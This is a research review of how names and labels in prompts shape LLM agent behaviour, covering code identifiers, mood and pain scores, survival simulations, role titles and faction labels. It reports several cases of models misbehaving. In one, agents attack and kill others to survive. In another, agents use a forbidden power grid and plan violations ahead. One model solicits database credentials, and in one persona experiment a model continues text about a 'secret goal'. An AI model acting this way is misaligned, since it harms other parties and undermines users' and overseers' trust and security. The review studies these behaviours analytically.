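A model can follow a name by treating it as accurate or by only repeating it. *Poisoned Identifiers Survive LLM Deobfuscation* (Guzmán Lorenzo, 2026) found that Claude Opus 4.6 could do one without the other. Guzmán Lorenzo put wrong names into two programs, obfuscated the programs (scrambled them so that they still ran but were hard to read), and asked the model to reconstruct readable code. In a physics simulation, the force that pushes points apart was called `attraction`, and the damping that slows them down was called `amplification`.

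The model kept wrong names in all eight baseline runs on the simulation and in all five on a route-finding program. Yet in 15 of 17 simulation runs where it kept a wrong name, it also described the operation correctly, for example by writing "Repulsion force strength" next to `attraction`. The author scored these descriptions alone and knew which names were wrong.

Instructing the model to check the names made no difference. Across three versions of the instruction, including one that warned the names might be adversarial, both wrong names survived in all nine runs. Asking for a fresh implementation worked much better. `attraction` appeared in one of five runs and `amplification` in none, and the route-finding program had appropriate names every time. The model could evidently find the right names, but it tended to preserve the existing ones when asked to recover a program, which is arguably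 a reasonable way to read the request.

The model kept even implausible wrong names, such as `combustion` for "repulsion" and `invoice` for a distance estimate. But it corrected wrong names when the original code was readable. The evidence comes from one author, two programs and a handful of runs per condition, so it shows that a recent model can behave this way but doesn't establish how often.

### People and reasoning models

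*Do Machines Struggle Where Humans Do?* (Le, Nguyen and Nguyen, 2026) compared how well seven small models and 50 computer science students predicted the output of 20 short functions. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for the students and the two best models, both of which were trained to reason at length before answering.

| | Original names | Uninformative names | Misleading names |
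|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 63.8 | 64.2 | 51.8 |
| SmolLM3-3B | 45.0 | 44.0 | 34.2 |
| All students | 40.5 | 38.7 | 38.0 |
| Beginners | 34.2 | 26.7 | 26.3 |
| Experts | 40.5 | 44.0 | 55.6 |

Uninformative names barely affected the two models, but misleading names lowered their scores by 11 to 12 points, so learning to reason at length had not made them immune. The other five models scored below 24% with all three kinds of name, so their scores had little room to fall.

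Students as a group lost only 2.5 points under misleading names, and the most experienced did better than with the original names, which no model did. Judging by the percentages, the most experienced students gave only a few dozen answers in each condition, so their gain may be partly luck. The four reasoning models tended to fail on the tasks that students found hard, with rank correlations of 0.30 to 0.47, while the other models showed almost no such relationship.

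Misleading names did not consistently make models more confident in their mistakes. In a separate set of 50 tasks, average confidence in wrong answers was higher with misleading names than with uninformative ones on 24 tasks and lower on 26.

### When the model cannot see the calculation

In all these tests the model could read the program, so in principle it could have ignored the names. When a state block contains a line like "desperation 38%", the model cannot see how the number was calculated, and the name may be its only evidence of what the number means. Names mattered little in Face/Off when nearby code settled the answer, so they may matter more when there is no code to read. This is an inference, since none of these studies tested a state block.

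Predicting numbers from a table is a closer comparison, because the model sees values without the process that produced them. *Variable names provide priors* (2026) compares prompts that have identical values in columns called x₁, x₂ and so on, with or without a list of the columns' original names. It concludes that the original names give models expectations that let them predict from less data.

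However, a model can do better with a true name than with a false one and still gain nothing from having a name. *Beyond Correctness* (2026) revisits an earlier experiment of this type using AUROC, a score on which 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. On one dataset, Credit-g, prompts with the original column names scored 0.09 higher than prompts with altered names, but 0.13 lower than prompts with the values alone. The values-only prompt also had a different layout, which may explain part of that gap.

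The effect could also be weaker in a scaffold, for two reasons. First, the model may see the events that produced a score, such as error messages and rejected replies, elsewhere in its context. Springdrift's agent correctly blamed the output gate while its desperation score was 80%. Second, a model asked about code has to interpret it, whereas an agent sorting email can ignore a mood score.

An operational label such as `rejections_last_5_cycles` provides some of the information that the missing code would have given. A placeholder avoids suggesting something false, but without a definition, neither the model nor a person reading the log could tell what the number measures.

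## Do words for moods, pain and survival make an agent act differently?

A mood score doesn't give a model a right answer, so researchers studying emotional and bodily words measure other outcomes, such as the tone of a reply, which cards the model picks or whether it attacks a neighbour. Some of these experiments found large changes in behaviour, but few were rename tests, so it is often unclear how much of a change came from the word.

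### A day of refusals

In 2026 a researcher ran 5,120 conversations in which 18 models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI went through a simulated working day at an invented lumber company. Each model played a data scientist who had to finish the monthly sales report by 5 p.m. or receive an unsatisfactory performance rating. Only the user had the figures. The user put the model off all day, said at 4:45 that the work would not happen, and handed over the figures only after several more refusals. The user's lines followed a fixed script regardless of the model's replies.

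The refusals alone had little effect, and the models stayed friendly or neutral. The researcher then added a few lines to the system prompt, giving the user's name as Mike and asking the model to use his name in every message. The added lines included the instruction "If you are upset at the user, call them Michael" and another to call him Mikey if the model was happy with him. With these lines, many models began to sound frustrated, and some threatened to take the matter to a manager.

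Google's Gemini models always switched to "Michael" early on. Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote that it was "incredibly upset" and begged for the figures. Anthropic's models nearly always switched too, but only as the user ruled out the last ways to get the data, and they sounded persistent rather than distressed. OpenAI's older models behaved similarly. Its newer ones rarely used the name and mostly became more formal.

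The effect also depended on where the word "upset" appeared. In one version, the model learned that people call the user Michael if they are upset with him only by looking up his name with a tool. Anthropic's and OpenAI's models mostly kept calling him Mike in an ordinary tone. The strongest shift towards upset-sounding replies came in another version, where the user told a story early in the conversation about getting into trouble and hearing the name "Michael", although GPT-5.5 never used the name. In one conversation, Claude Opus 4.8 brought up the story and promised not to use the name to put pressure on the user.

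These results might mean that models pay less attention to emotional words in tool results, which would matter to anyone deciding where to print a mood score, or they might reflect the wording, which changed along with the location. The system prompt said "if you are upset", while the tool result described what other people do. The story contained an emotional scene as well as the word, and the researcher notes that separating their effects would take a version in which the user states the same facts drily.

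### How upset did the replies sound?

A model could write "Michael" just because the instructions called for it, so the researcher also measured tone without the name. A program blanked out the names in every reply and converted the remaining text into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. A simple classifier learned to tell 5,028 replies that used the upset name from 26,720 that used the ordinary one. The researcher scored each model with a classifier trained on the other models' replies, so that the model's own habits wouldn't affect its score.

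To check the classifier, the researcher rated 150 replies by hand with the names hidden. Among the more capable models, the classifier scored a reply rated as upset higher than one rated as neutral about 94% of the time. Ranking replies only by the name they used gave 82%, and the researcher rated a third of the replies that used the upset name as neutral. The classifier also worked nearly as well on replies from the same point in the conversation, so it was not merely detecting that the day was almost over.

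The models also stayed close to their calm baseline on this measure when nobody had mentioned being upset. The measure is limited because the only human rater also designed the experiment, and all the conversations used one job and one script.

The largest doubt is whether the models were only playing a role. An instruction that begins "if you are upset" makes the model consider in every message whether it is upset, and would be pointless if the answer were always no. A model could reasonably infer that it should play an assistant who gets upset. The researcher calls this method acting and accepts that the data cannot distinguish it from a state that the word sets off. The story version weakens the objection a little, because its only added instruction was to address the user by name, but a story about an upset person could also suggest a role. Nearly all the models stopped calling the user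 "Michael" once the user cooperated, which fits both explanations.

The comparison also changed more than one word, since the original prompt didn't name the user, ask the model to use a name or mention being happy. A closer test would keep all three names and replace only the condition, for example with "if the user has refused twice, call them Michael". If the replies then stayed friendly, the word "upset" would be responsible for the change in tone, rather than the naming rule.

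Beyond the change in tone, Gemini 3.5 Flash asked the user to paste login credentials for the database into the chat in about 6.6% of its conversations, which other models almost never did. OpenAI's models asked for access to the dashboard or an exported file, and Claude models suggested that the user ask a colleague. The researcher attributes Gemini's requests to frustration but doesn't break the rate down by condition. With 32 conversations in each of at most ten conditions, 6.6% is no more than about 21 conversations. This is the most worrying result for anyone deploying an agent, but it is less clearly linked to the word "upset" than the change in tone is.

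### Angry models at the card table

A model can sound angry without changing its decisions. *Can Induced Emotion Bias LLM Behaviors in Sequential Decision Making?* (Ho, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested decisions with the Iowa Gambling Task, a card game that psychologists use to study learning under uncertainty. The player draws 100 times from four decks. Two decks pay $100 per draw but lose money overall because of large penalties, while the other two pay $50 per draw and make money overall. The score is the number of draws from the good decks minus the number from the bad ones.

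Before the game, the model wrote a scene of about 100 words that would make it feel a given emotion, without naming the emotion. The researchers then placed the scene in the conversation as the model's own answer to the question "How are you feeling right now?" One scene for anger described a friend who lost a job to someone undeserving. Three human readers identified the intended emotion in 73, 76 and 79 of 80 scenes. The instructions ruled out only the target word, so other emotional words remained, such as "frustration" in the scene about the friend.

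Four open models with roughly 4 to 20 billion parameters played the game in three agent designs. Most comparisons showed no significant effect of anger. GPT-oss-20b, in a design that kept notes on its strategy, averaged 7.67 over the first 40 draws without the angry scene and 7.56 with it. Qwen2.5-7B, in the simplest design, fell from −4.11 to −11.67 with anger, but this difference was not significant either. There were only 18 games per condition, so the study could have missed sizeable effects.

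Anger had effects in some combinations of model and design. When GPT-oss-20b kept notes and did badly in the first 20 draws, it recovered less in the next 20 if it had started with the angry scene. No other model clearly showed this pattern. In the simplest design, anger made Qwen2.5-7B settle on a deck about 11 draws earlier, but made GPT-oss-20b settle later. Ho and colleagues found that such changes did not consistently improve or worsen choices. They tested many combinations, so some of the differences may be due to chance, although chance is unlikely to explain the 11-draw shift (p = 0.0003).

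The two experiments differ in too many ways to show that naming an emotion affects a model and describing one does not. The "upset" instruction applied to every message, while the angry scene appeared once before a long game. The first experiment used much larger models and measured tone, while the second measured choices. Ho and colleagues also had no condition that named the emotion. Still, their results are a reason not to treat a change in tone as evidence of a change in decisions. A "desperation" score like Springdrift's could change the tone of an agent's log entries without changing its tool calls, so a test of the label would have to measure both.

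### A penalty that exists only in words

Unlike "upset", words like "pain" give a model something to avoid. In *Can LLMs make trade-offs involving stipulated pain and pleasure states?* (2024), Keeling, Street and colleagues asked nine models to score as many points as possible by choosing 1, 2 or 3, with each number worth that many points. They told the models that choosing 3 would also bring "a momentary feeling of pain". One version of the game rated the pain from 1 to 10, where 10 was the worst imaginable, and another described it in words from "extremely mild" to "excruciating". Each model played 50 times at each level. When there was no penalty, all nine chose 3 every time.

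With the numerical ratings, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Command R+ took the points when the pain was low and gave them up when it was high. Keeling and colleagues fitted this curve to the choices:

`Pr(choose 3) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(β₀ + β₁ × pain)))`

A model switches when the pain equals −β₀/β₁, where the probability of choosing 3 falls to one half. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, β₁ was −2.79, so each additional point of pain multiplied the odds of choosing 3 by about 0.06, making the change almost a step. The multipliers for GPT-4o and Command R+ were 0.20 and 0.23.

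Other models did not weigh the two considerations in this way. Gemini 1.5 Pro and PaLM 2 avoided even the mildest pain. Gemini's safety training may have taught it to avoid anything harmful. PaLM 2 had no such training, but its control tokens, which were meant to reduce toxic output, may have made it cautious too. Llama 3.1-405b became less likely to choose 3 as the numerical pain ratings rose, but its choices did not change with the verbal descriptions. Command R+ gave up the points when the pain was "extremely intense" but took them again when it was "excruciating", so it may not have ranked the words as intended. The same could happen with a scaffold that prints "severe" or "critical" instead of a number.

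The experiment varied the intensity of the penalty but always called it "pain", which shows that the stated intensity mattered under that name. The control removed the penalty instead of giving it a neutral name. In a second version of the game, choosing 2 brought pleasure, and Gemini 1.5 Pro, PaLM 2 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet nearly always maximized points. That version changed the word, but it also replaced the penalty with a reward and attached it to a different option.

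Nothing happens to the model after it chooses 3, so the penalty consists entirely of the sentence that describes it. No experiment on this game could therefore vary the word and the stated consequence separately. The model would have no reason to avoid a penalty described as "a momentary feeling of var0", and it would have a different reason to avoid one described as a fine. Keeling and colleagues also leave open whether pain motivates the models or whether they only represent how it motivates people. Evidence from inside a model may help to answer that question.

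### Energy, death and one extra sentence

Simulations published since then name quantities that change over many turns with bodily words. In Masumori and Ikegami (2025), *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?*, agents move around a grid and receive a line such as "Current Energy: 343". Moving uses 2 units, staying still uses 1, and reaching a food source adds 50. According to the prompt, agents whose energy runs out "die and are removed from the world". Agents can share energy with their neighbours, or attack and kill them to take it.

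The prompt asks the agents to describe their "thoughts and feelings" before every action, which invites them to answer as living creatures would, but it does not tell them to survive.

In the harshest test, two agents started next to each other with 20 units each and no food in sight. GPT-4o attacked in 83.3% of trials and the two Gemini models in 50%, while the other five models never attacked. When the sentence "You are a player in a simulation game" was added to the prompt, GPT-4o's attack rate fell to 16.7%. Gemini 2.5 Pro's stayed at 50%, and Gemini 2.5 Flash's fell to zero according to the results table, though the paper's text describes the opposite.

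The percentages fit six trials per condition, which would mean that GPT-4o went from five attacks to one. By Fisher's exact test, a difference at least this large would arise by chance about 8% of the time. Masumori and Ikegami suggest that the drop is evidence of a genuine survival instinct, because GPT-4o attacked less when told it was only playing a game. But the extra sentence didn't change the energy levels, energy use or the rule about death. If the drop is real, the attacks depended on how GPT-4o interpreted its situation. That would also be true if it was continuing a familiar kind of story about starvation.

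The prompt calls a number "energy" and says that it falls with every step and that an agent is removed from the world when it runs out. An agent that attacks at 20 units might be responding to the associations of "energy" and "die", might have worked out that it had at most 20 steps left, or might be avoiding removal however it is described. In preliminary tests, replacing "attack and kill" with "attack and eliminate" or just "attack" made little difference. This partly tests the effect of renaming the action, but Masumori and Ikegami do not report showing the same values under neutral names for energy and death.

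Such a test would be easy to run here because, unlike in the pain game, the number controls something. The simulation could print "units: 20" with a note that an agent at zero takes no further turns. If the attack rate stayed the same, the words "energy" and "die" would have contributed little. A second test could keep "energy" but let agents keep taking turns at zero, to see whether the word alone has an effect.

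The paper's other main result has a similar ambiguity. Agents were told to collect treasure to the north within 20 steps. When the path was safe, GPT-4o, GPT-4.1-mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku complied in every trial. When it led through a poison zone, with a warning that anyone who stepped in it would "die soon", they complied in a third of trials. GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro complied every time in both cases. An agent may turn back to protect itself, or because it predicts that it would die before reaching the treasure and fail the task anyway.

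### Guilt under the name of a hormone

*Survival at Any Cost?* (Mohammadi and Yavari, 2025) pairs the label with an explanation of how to feel. Four copies of a model have to last 13 turns while losing one unit of power per turn. They can draw on a small shared battery or a forbidden grid, which gives 10 units at a time but takes power from hospitals and homes. The prompt calls using the grid "a major ethical violation" but also makes survival the agent's primary goal.

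The scaffold keeps two variables for each agent, called cortisol and endorphin after a stress hormone and a group of natural painkillers. Cortisol rises by 10 each time the agent taps the grid and falls by 1 per turn. Endorphin rises when agents share power or gather at a discussion table. In the basic version, the model's input includes neither number. When cortisol passes a threshold, the scaffold adds "High Cortisol: I feel a strong sense of guilt" to the input, along with a sentence about an impulse to correct the mistake. High endorphin produces a message about satisfaction and connection to the group.

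Mohammadi and Yavari tried this on two of the models that had tapped the grid most. They also tested a version with no hormone variables, whose system prompt stated that tapping the grid brings guilt and an impulse to make amends, and that sharing power brings satisfaction. The table gives the average number of forbidden taps per run when power was scarce, totaled across all four agents.

| Version | Gemini 2.0 Flash | Qwen2.5-72B |
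|---|---|---|
| No messages about feelings | 36.0 | 31.3 |
| Guilt and satisfaction messages | 8.2 | 6.9 |
| Guilt messages only | 8.8 | 8.9 |
| Satisfaction messages only | 33.1 | 20.3 |
| Fixed description in the system prompt | 8.5 | 20.8 |

The guilt messages reduced Gemini's tapping from about nine times per agent to about two. The fixed description reduced it just as much, so having the variable rise and fall added almost nothing. For Qwen, the messages reduced tapping much more than the fixed description when power was scarce, but the two versions tied at 5.7 taps when supply was moderate. When supply was plentiful, both models tapped less under the fixed description. The changing variable had a clear advantage in only one of the six comparisons across two models and three levels of supply.

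Timing may explain that exception. Agents knew from the fixed description that guilt would follow, and some planned around it by deciding to tap the grid now and help the others later. The scaffold's message appeared only after an agent had tapped the grid, so agents could not plan for it in the same way the first time.

None of these versions reported the same event under a neutral name, such as "grid_taps_last_3_turns: 1". The guilt message contains a hormone's name, a first-person statement of feeling and an impulse to make amends, which is close to an instruction. The hormone's name may well be the least important part, since Mohammadi and Yavari say they chose the two names for convenience, and people associate cortisol with stress more than with guilt. A researcher could test what the name contributes by printing "High Cortisol" alone. Another test could leave out the name, report the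 tap in plain terms and ask the agent to make up for it.

### Panic as a pair of numbers

Affect variables can also have drier names, such as valence and arousal. In the crowd simulation of Durupinar (2026), *How Affect Propagates Among LLM Agents*, each agent has a valence, from unpleasant to pleasant, and an arousal, from calm to excited, both scored between −1 and 1. Each agent also has a five-trait personality profile that includes neuroticism, the tendency to feel negative emotions. The model, usually Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, receives these values with a description of the surrounding crowd. It then updates the agent's valence and arousal and chooses a facial expression, a gesture, a sound and a way of moving.

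In one test, Durupinar gave agents in a harmless scene the values for panic, a valence of −0.6 and an arousal of 0.7. An agent with low neuroticism kept a neutral face and walked purposefully in all 40 samples, while one with high neuroticism frowned, moved in an agitated way and shielded itself in all 40. The same affect values under the same names produced very different behaviour depending on neuroticism, another labelled number in the prompt. The 40 samples came from one prompt at a setting that allowed little randomness, so they are weaker evidence than they seem.

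Neuroticism had an equally strong effect on whole crowds. Durupinar had agents evacuate a building after an ambiguous alarm, with none of them panicking at the start. Agents showed signs of alarm 4% of the time when average neuroticism was 0.3, 70% when it was 0.6, and 98% when it was 0.9.

As in the pain game, these tests changed a variable's value but kept its name. Durupinar also tested seven versions of the prompt in single scenes. Plainer and more formal wordings changed the resulting valence by at most 0.06. Leaving out the personality profile erased the difference between calm and neurotic agents, but this removed the trait's name and its value together. None of the versions renamed valence, arousal or neuroticism, so the tests don't show how much of the effect came from the words themselves. A number called "trait_5" would need a definition before the model could use it, and a definition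 that mentioned negative emotions would convey most of what the name did.

GPT-4o-mini hardly reacted to the same labels. Durupinar placed a group of agents meant to start a panic at one end of a long line of people and watched whether it spread. With Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, the panic spread to at least some of the others in every run. With GPT-4o-mini, it spread to nobody in 20 runs, because the agents meant to start it showed signs of alarm only 3% of the time, compared with 98% for Gemini. A label tested on one model may therefore work differently on another.

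The same line of people provides some evidence on how words for feelings compare with words for events. Durupinar let agents perceive only one type of signal from their neighbours at a time. Agents were in a state of panic 9% of the time when they perceived nothing, 16% when they could perceive only faces, and 31% when they could perceive only gestures. Part of the gap arose because agents came across alarming gestures more often than fearful faces. But agents were also in a state of panic 80% of the times they perceived an alarming gesture, compared with 60% for a fearful face. Their written reasoning suggests that they took a fearful face as a neighbour's private feeling, and a neighbour shielding itself as a sign of danger nearby.

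If this carries over to state blocks, an operational label could sometimes influence an agent's actions more than an evocative one. An agent that reads "rejections_last_5_cycles: 2" can tell that something has gone wrong and investigate the rejections, whereas "fear: 2" describes only a feeling.

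## What do the names given to agents, roles and situations change?

A label can also describe an agent or situation instead of a single quantity. A scaffold might label the model a judge, the sender of a message a vice-president, or the model's partner an agent running on another company's model. Some experiments on these labels were rename tests, unlike most of the work on moods and pain.

### A name as evidence about a character

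Persona prompting means telling a model who it is, as in "You are an experienced editor." The developer usually has a few traits in mind, such as care over grammar, and the model fills in the rest. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) explains how a model might do this.

A model trained to predict all kinds of writing learns to simulate the people and characters in it. Developers then train it on conversations in which one character, the Assistant, helps users. According to Marks and colleagues, this later training mostly refines the Assistant's character, which then largely determines how the finished system behaves. Each training example is evidence of what the character is like. In one experiment they cite, a model trained to use archaic names for birds then gave the number of US states as 38. A writer who used those names probably lived in the nineteenth century.

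Words in the context can serve as evidence too. In simplified form, the idea is:

`Pr(reply | context) = Σ Pr(reply | character, context) × Pr(character | context)`

The sum covers every character that might be speaking, and a label changes how likely each one is. Suppose a model assigns 1% probability to a panicky character and 99% to the usual calm Assistant, and the word "desperation" is ten times as likely to appear around the panicky one. By Bayes' rule, seeing the word raises the panicky character's probability to about 9%. More text typical of that character would raise it further, and text typical of the Assistant would lower it. The same label might therefore have little effect in one prompt and a large effect in another, depending on the rest of the text.

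A name can also lead a model to show a trait that the prompt never mentions. Marks and colleagues describe a 2023 experiment in which researchers trained a model on many rewordings of the sentence "The AI Assistant Pangolin responds in German." When they told the model to respond as Pangolin, it wrote in German, although its training included no examples of Pangolin doing so. The model had learned to associate the name with that fact during training. A name without such associations, like "Agent-A", should have much less effect.

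Marks and colleagues also wrote the opening of Claude Opus 4's reasoning, "I should be careful not to reveal my secret goal of", and the model continued with "making paperclips", a stock example from stories about AI takeover. They consider it very unlikely that training rewarded this goal, and think the model borrowed it from fictional AIs. By the same reasoning, a model asked to fill in a field called `hidden_agenda` might invent a hidden agenda.

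### How complete is this account?

Marks and colleagues are unsure how much of a model's behaviour the Assistant's character explains. At one extreme, the model could have alien goals and play the Assistant only as long as that served them. At the other, it could be a neutral simulator in which only the characters have goals. Training might also produce a simple mechanism that switches between characters, for example to keep users engaged, even if no character had that goal. If so, knowing which character a name suggests would not be enough to predict what the system does.

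The account also fits some behaviour poorly. Models make mistakes that people rarely make, such as claiming that 9.11 is larger than 9.9, and certain strings of near-gibberish get them to comply with harmful requests. Marks and colleagues suggest that even then the model is still simulating the Assistant, but badly. That is plausible, but it makes the account hard to refute, because almost any odd behaviour could count as a bad simulation.

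Another test shows that a trained assistant no longer only predicts text. Marks and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 an unfinished message from a user who was flipping a coin. Heads meant the user would set a task the model likes, and tails meant a harmful one. The model completed the message with "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time. Before assistant training, the same model typically gave the two outcomes about equal probability across many versions of the test. The Assistant's preferences had therefore affected text that was supposed to be the user's.

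The account predicts that names can bring in unstated traits, but it doesn't specify which traits or how strongly. Those questions need experiments.

### Declaring a trait irrelevant

If one stated trait brings in others, a developer might try to cancel the extras by ruling them out. Ren, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Persona Following Is Not Selective Control*, tested whether this works by having models play users with a given attitude to risk. In one question, the user had to choose between a vivid tangerine phone case and a muted pewter one. With two options, the influence of the risk description on the choice of colour is:

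`S = |Pr(tangerine | likes risk) − Pr(tangerine | dislikes risk)|`

When the prompt did not mention colour, the attitude to risk changed such choices in all 13 models tested. This is not necessarily a mistake, since people who like risk may also like bright colours. The researchers then added a sentence about the unrelated trait and counted how often S still exceeded 0.15. They used five open models and 477 test cases, some of which paired attitudes to time with choices of sound.

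When the added sentence described a clear preference, such as a strong liking for muted finishes, S exceeded 0.15 in at most 3.6% of cases for any model. When it described a user with no consistent leaning, S exceeded 0.15 in 37.7% to 76.3% of cases, depending on the model. A user with no leaning may choose one colour more often than the other, but how often should not depend on how the user feels about risk.

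When the models failed to follow a statement in the prompt, they could often still report it correctly. In another test, they chose between two investment funds for a user with no colour preference, and were told that the brochure colours were random. Changing the user's appetite for risk changed the probability of choosing the volatile fund by 95 percentage points on average when that fund had the vivid brochure, but by only 69.5 points when it had the muted one. Three of the five models accounted for the gap, and two of those, Qwen3-32B and Gemma-2-27B, correctly reported the user's lack of a colour preference at least 97% of the time. Asking a model whether a label matters is therefore a poor way to test whether the label affects its choices.

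Ren and colleagues traced most of the effect to the step where the model compares the options and refers back to the description of the user. Blocking that step cut the unwanted influence by 72% to 88%. It also removed nearly all of the description's intended effect on choices about risk, because the model used the same route for both.

This suggests that adding "this score has no bearing on your task" to a scaffold might not stop a mood score from having an effect. The evidence is indirect, because the models were playing users rather than working as agents, and they chose between options that otherwise differed little. On questions about red and blue items of equal vividness, the effect was almost absent in two models but appeared on more than four-fifths of the items in two others.

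### Judges, mentors and experts

Choi, Kwon and colleagues (2026) tested role names more directly in *Belief in Authority*. They took conversations in which two agents, both called "General Public", discussed which of two texts was better. They then renamed the second agent "Judge", "Mentor", "Expert" or one of six other titles, without changing the conversation, and had the agents score the texts at several points in the discussion.

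On one set of texts, giving the second agent a title other than "General Public" made it less likely to agree with the first agent's opening verdict. With GPT-4o, the second agent agreed in 91% of cases when both agents were "General Public", 65% when it was an expert and 54% when it was a judge. With DeepSeek R1, agreement fell from 94% to between 80% and 88%, depending on the title.

By the fourth turn, DeepSeek R1's first agent agreed with the second agent's early verdict in at least 96% of cases on these texts, whether or not the second agent had a title. Choi and colleagues conclude that titled agents gain influence mainly by keeping their positions while untitled agents give way. GPT-4o's results are harder to interpret because it often scored the two texts as equal.

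They also conclude that titles based on expertise or personal respect, such as "Expert" and "Mentor", have more influence than formal ones like "Judge". Their figures support this only in part. With the conversation held fixed, agreement between DeepSeek R1's agents rose on one set of texts by about 11 points for formal titles and 15 to 16 points for the other two types. On the other set, it rose by about 9 points for all three.

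Choi and colleagues chose a task with no correct answer, so their results cannot show whether an expert title makes a model more accurate. Other researchers have tested this and mostly found no benefit. *When "A Helpful Assistant" Is Not Really Helpful* (Zheng et al., 2024) tested 162 roles on factual questions and found that adding a role did not improve accuracy overall. In December 2025, researchers at the Wharton School reported a similar result for six models on graduate-level questions. Telling a model that it was an expert in the subject, which gives it no new knowledge, made no significant difference except in one model. Roles such as "toddler", which can lead a model to hide what it knows, generally lowered scores.

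### A wrong conclusion from the vice-president

A title can also affect how an agent treats someone else's claim. In an experiment by Ma, Shukla and colleagues (2026), in *EAIR*, an internal software change had taken down a company's payment system for 47 minutes. One agent wrongly blamed an outside vendor, and a second agent had to review the claim and publish an official cause. The reviewer could open records that showed what had happened, but it did not have to.

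The wrong conclusion had the same wording each time, but its source was a vice-president of engineering, a senior lawyer, an intern or an agent with no title. Ten models played the reviewer, for a total of 120 runs per source.

| Source of the claim | Reviewer opened no relevant record | Reviewer publicly blamed the vendor |
|---|---|---|
| Vice-president | 26 of 120 | 24 of 120 (20.0%) |
| Lawyer | 9 of 120 | 8 of 120 (6.7%) |
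| Intern | 3 of 120 | 2 of 120 (1.7%) |
| No title | 4 of 120 | 5 of 120 (4.2%) |

The two columns are close because the reviewers' errors came almost entirely from not checking. Of the 42 reviewers that opened no relevant record, 37 blamed the vendor, compared with two of the 438 that opened at least one. The vice-president's claim made reviewers less likely to open the records, but it was no more persuasive than the other agents' claims once a reviewer had seen the evidence. The differences between the lawyer, the intern and the untitled agent were small enough to be due to chance.

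However, the prompt gave the vice-president control over the reviewer's staffing and performance ratings as well as a title, and the simulation penalized the reviewer with "career risk" points for opening restricted records or publishing a correction. Ma and colleagues separated the title from the power in a smaller experiment with 48 runs on three models, two of them chosen because they had been easily swayed. The table gives the share of runs in which the reviewer published a wrong cause.

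| | With power over the reviewer | Without power |
|---|---|---|
| Vice-president | 50.0% | 25.0% |
| Engineer | 58.3% | 33.3% |

Power raised the error rate by 25 points (p = 0.07), while the vice-president's title lowered it by about 8 points. With only 12 runs in each cell, neither difference is conclusive, and a modest effect of the title could easily have gone undetected. Still, most of the apparent deference to a title in the main experiment may have been a response to the consequences that came with it.

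The models also differed widely. When the claim came from the vice-president, four of the ten never blamed the vendor, while Grok 4.20 blamed the vendor in 8 of its 12 runs.

### Family names and factions

Agents can also respond to labels that carry no rank. In *Prompted Identity Degrades Cooperation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, Del Giudice, Palma and colleagues (2026) had groups of 9, 12 or 25 agents play two games. Each group drew on up to five families of open models, such as Google's Gemma and Alibaba's Qwen. In one game, the group had to elect a leader by giving one candidate at least three-quarters of the votes within 20 rounds. In each round, every agent voted and sent its vote, with a short message, to two agents of its choice. In the other game, agents voted to remove one another until the group had shrunk to a set size. The group succeeded or failed together, so no agent gained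 by favouring its own family.

The agents saw no family labels, everyone's true family label, or false labels that the researchers had shuffled. To look for factions, the researchers linked agents according to how often one adopted a vote that another had sent it. A program sorted the agents into clusters based on these links, and the researchers scored how well the clusters matched the labels. The score is about 0 when the clusters are unrelated to the labels and 1 when they match exactly. Each experiment had 50 runs, and the table gives the range of average scores.

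| What the agents saw | Electing a leader | Removing members |
|---|---|---|
| No family labels | 0.02–0.08 | 0.02–0.08 |
| True labels | 0.24–0.53 | 0.55–0.76 |
| False labels | 0.18–0.35 | 0.55–0.69 |

By the researchers' statistical criteria, factions appeared in all 24 experiments with true or false labels and in none of the 12 without labels. False labels split the groups almost as strongly as true ones, and the factions followed the false labels much more closely than the agents' real model families. A Gemma model that was told it was Qwen tended to side with other agents labelled Qwen.

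Names like "Qwen" have reputations, so the researchers repeated the experiments with colours such as teal and coral. Factions appeared every time. In the removal game with 12 agents, true colour labels gave scores of 0.67 and 0.69, slightly higher than the 0.59 and 0.62 for real family names. A label with no relevant meaning can therefore change behaviour if some agents share it and others do not. Agents in the unlabelled runs also needed individual identifiers to vote, but these did not create factions.

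The labels made the groups less effective. With true labels, electing a leader took about 1.4 times as many rounds and 1.8 times as much generated text. In the removal game, the success rate of 12-agent groups fell by 39%. Del Giudice and colleagues also had groups elect a leader whose answer to a hard science question counted as the group's answer. Labelled groups were right about 10% less often than unlabelled ones.

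"Faction" may suggest more loyalty than the agents had. A group that must agree on a name needs a starting point, and a shared label is an obvious one when little else distinguishes the agents. The agents mentioned families in their messages when they could see labels. The removal game may have further encouraged splits by family, because it ended when the group was as small as its smallest family, so one family could survive intact. Splits were weaker in the leader game, which had no such feature. An agent that knew its partners' skills or past work might pay less attention to their family, but these experiments did not test that. They also used fairly small open models.

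### When real names make agents more alike

Real model names had a different effect in an open-ended conversation. In *Who Am I, and Who Else Is Here?* (El Kandoussi, 2026), seven models planned a food delivery app in a group chat. The system prompt contained only the agent's own name and a list of the others. In one version the names were neutral, such as "Agent-A", and in another they were the models' real names, such as "LLaMA 4 Maverick" and "GPT-OSS 120B".

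Two other models classified every message by whether it showed behaviours such as taking the lead, agreeing or discussing technical design. This gave each agent a profile, a list of how often it did each thing. El Kandoussi compared the profiles by cosine similarity:

`cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| × |b|)`

The average similarity between agents' behaviour was 0.56 with neutral names and 0.77 with real ones (p = 0.001), on a scale from 0 for two agents with no behaviour in common to 1 for two that show the behaviours in the same proportions. For comparison, a group of copies of a single model scored 0.85. With real names, all the agents talked more about technical design, and they led and agreed less.

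This does not contradict the results on factions. Del Giudice and colleagues measured whose votes an agent adopted, while El Kandoussi measured how it talked. Agents that talk alike can still split into factions. The labels also differed, since each real model name belonged to one agent, whereas several agents shared each family label.

One possible explanation, based on the persona selection model, is that "Agent-A" leaves a model free to act like any member of a team, while "GPT-OSS 120B" names an AI system and may evoke a more uniform technical character. But model names also reveal the maker and often the size of each model, and the experiment could not separate the effects of these clues. El Kandoussi recommends neutral names to preserve variety, but did not measure whether the more varied groups produced better plans.

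### The name of the game

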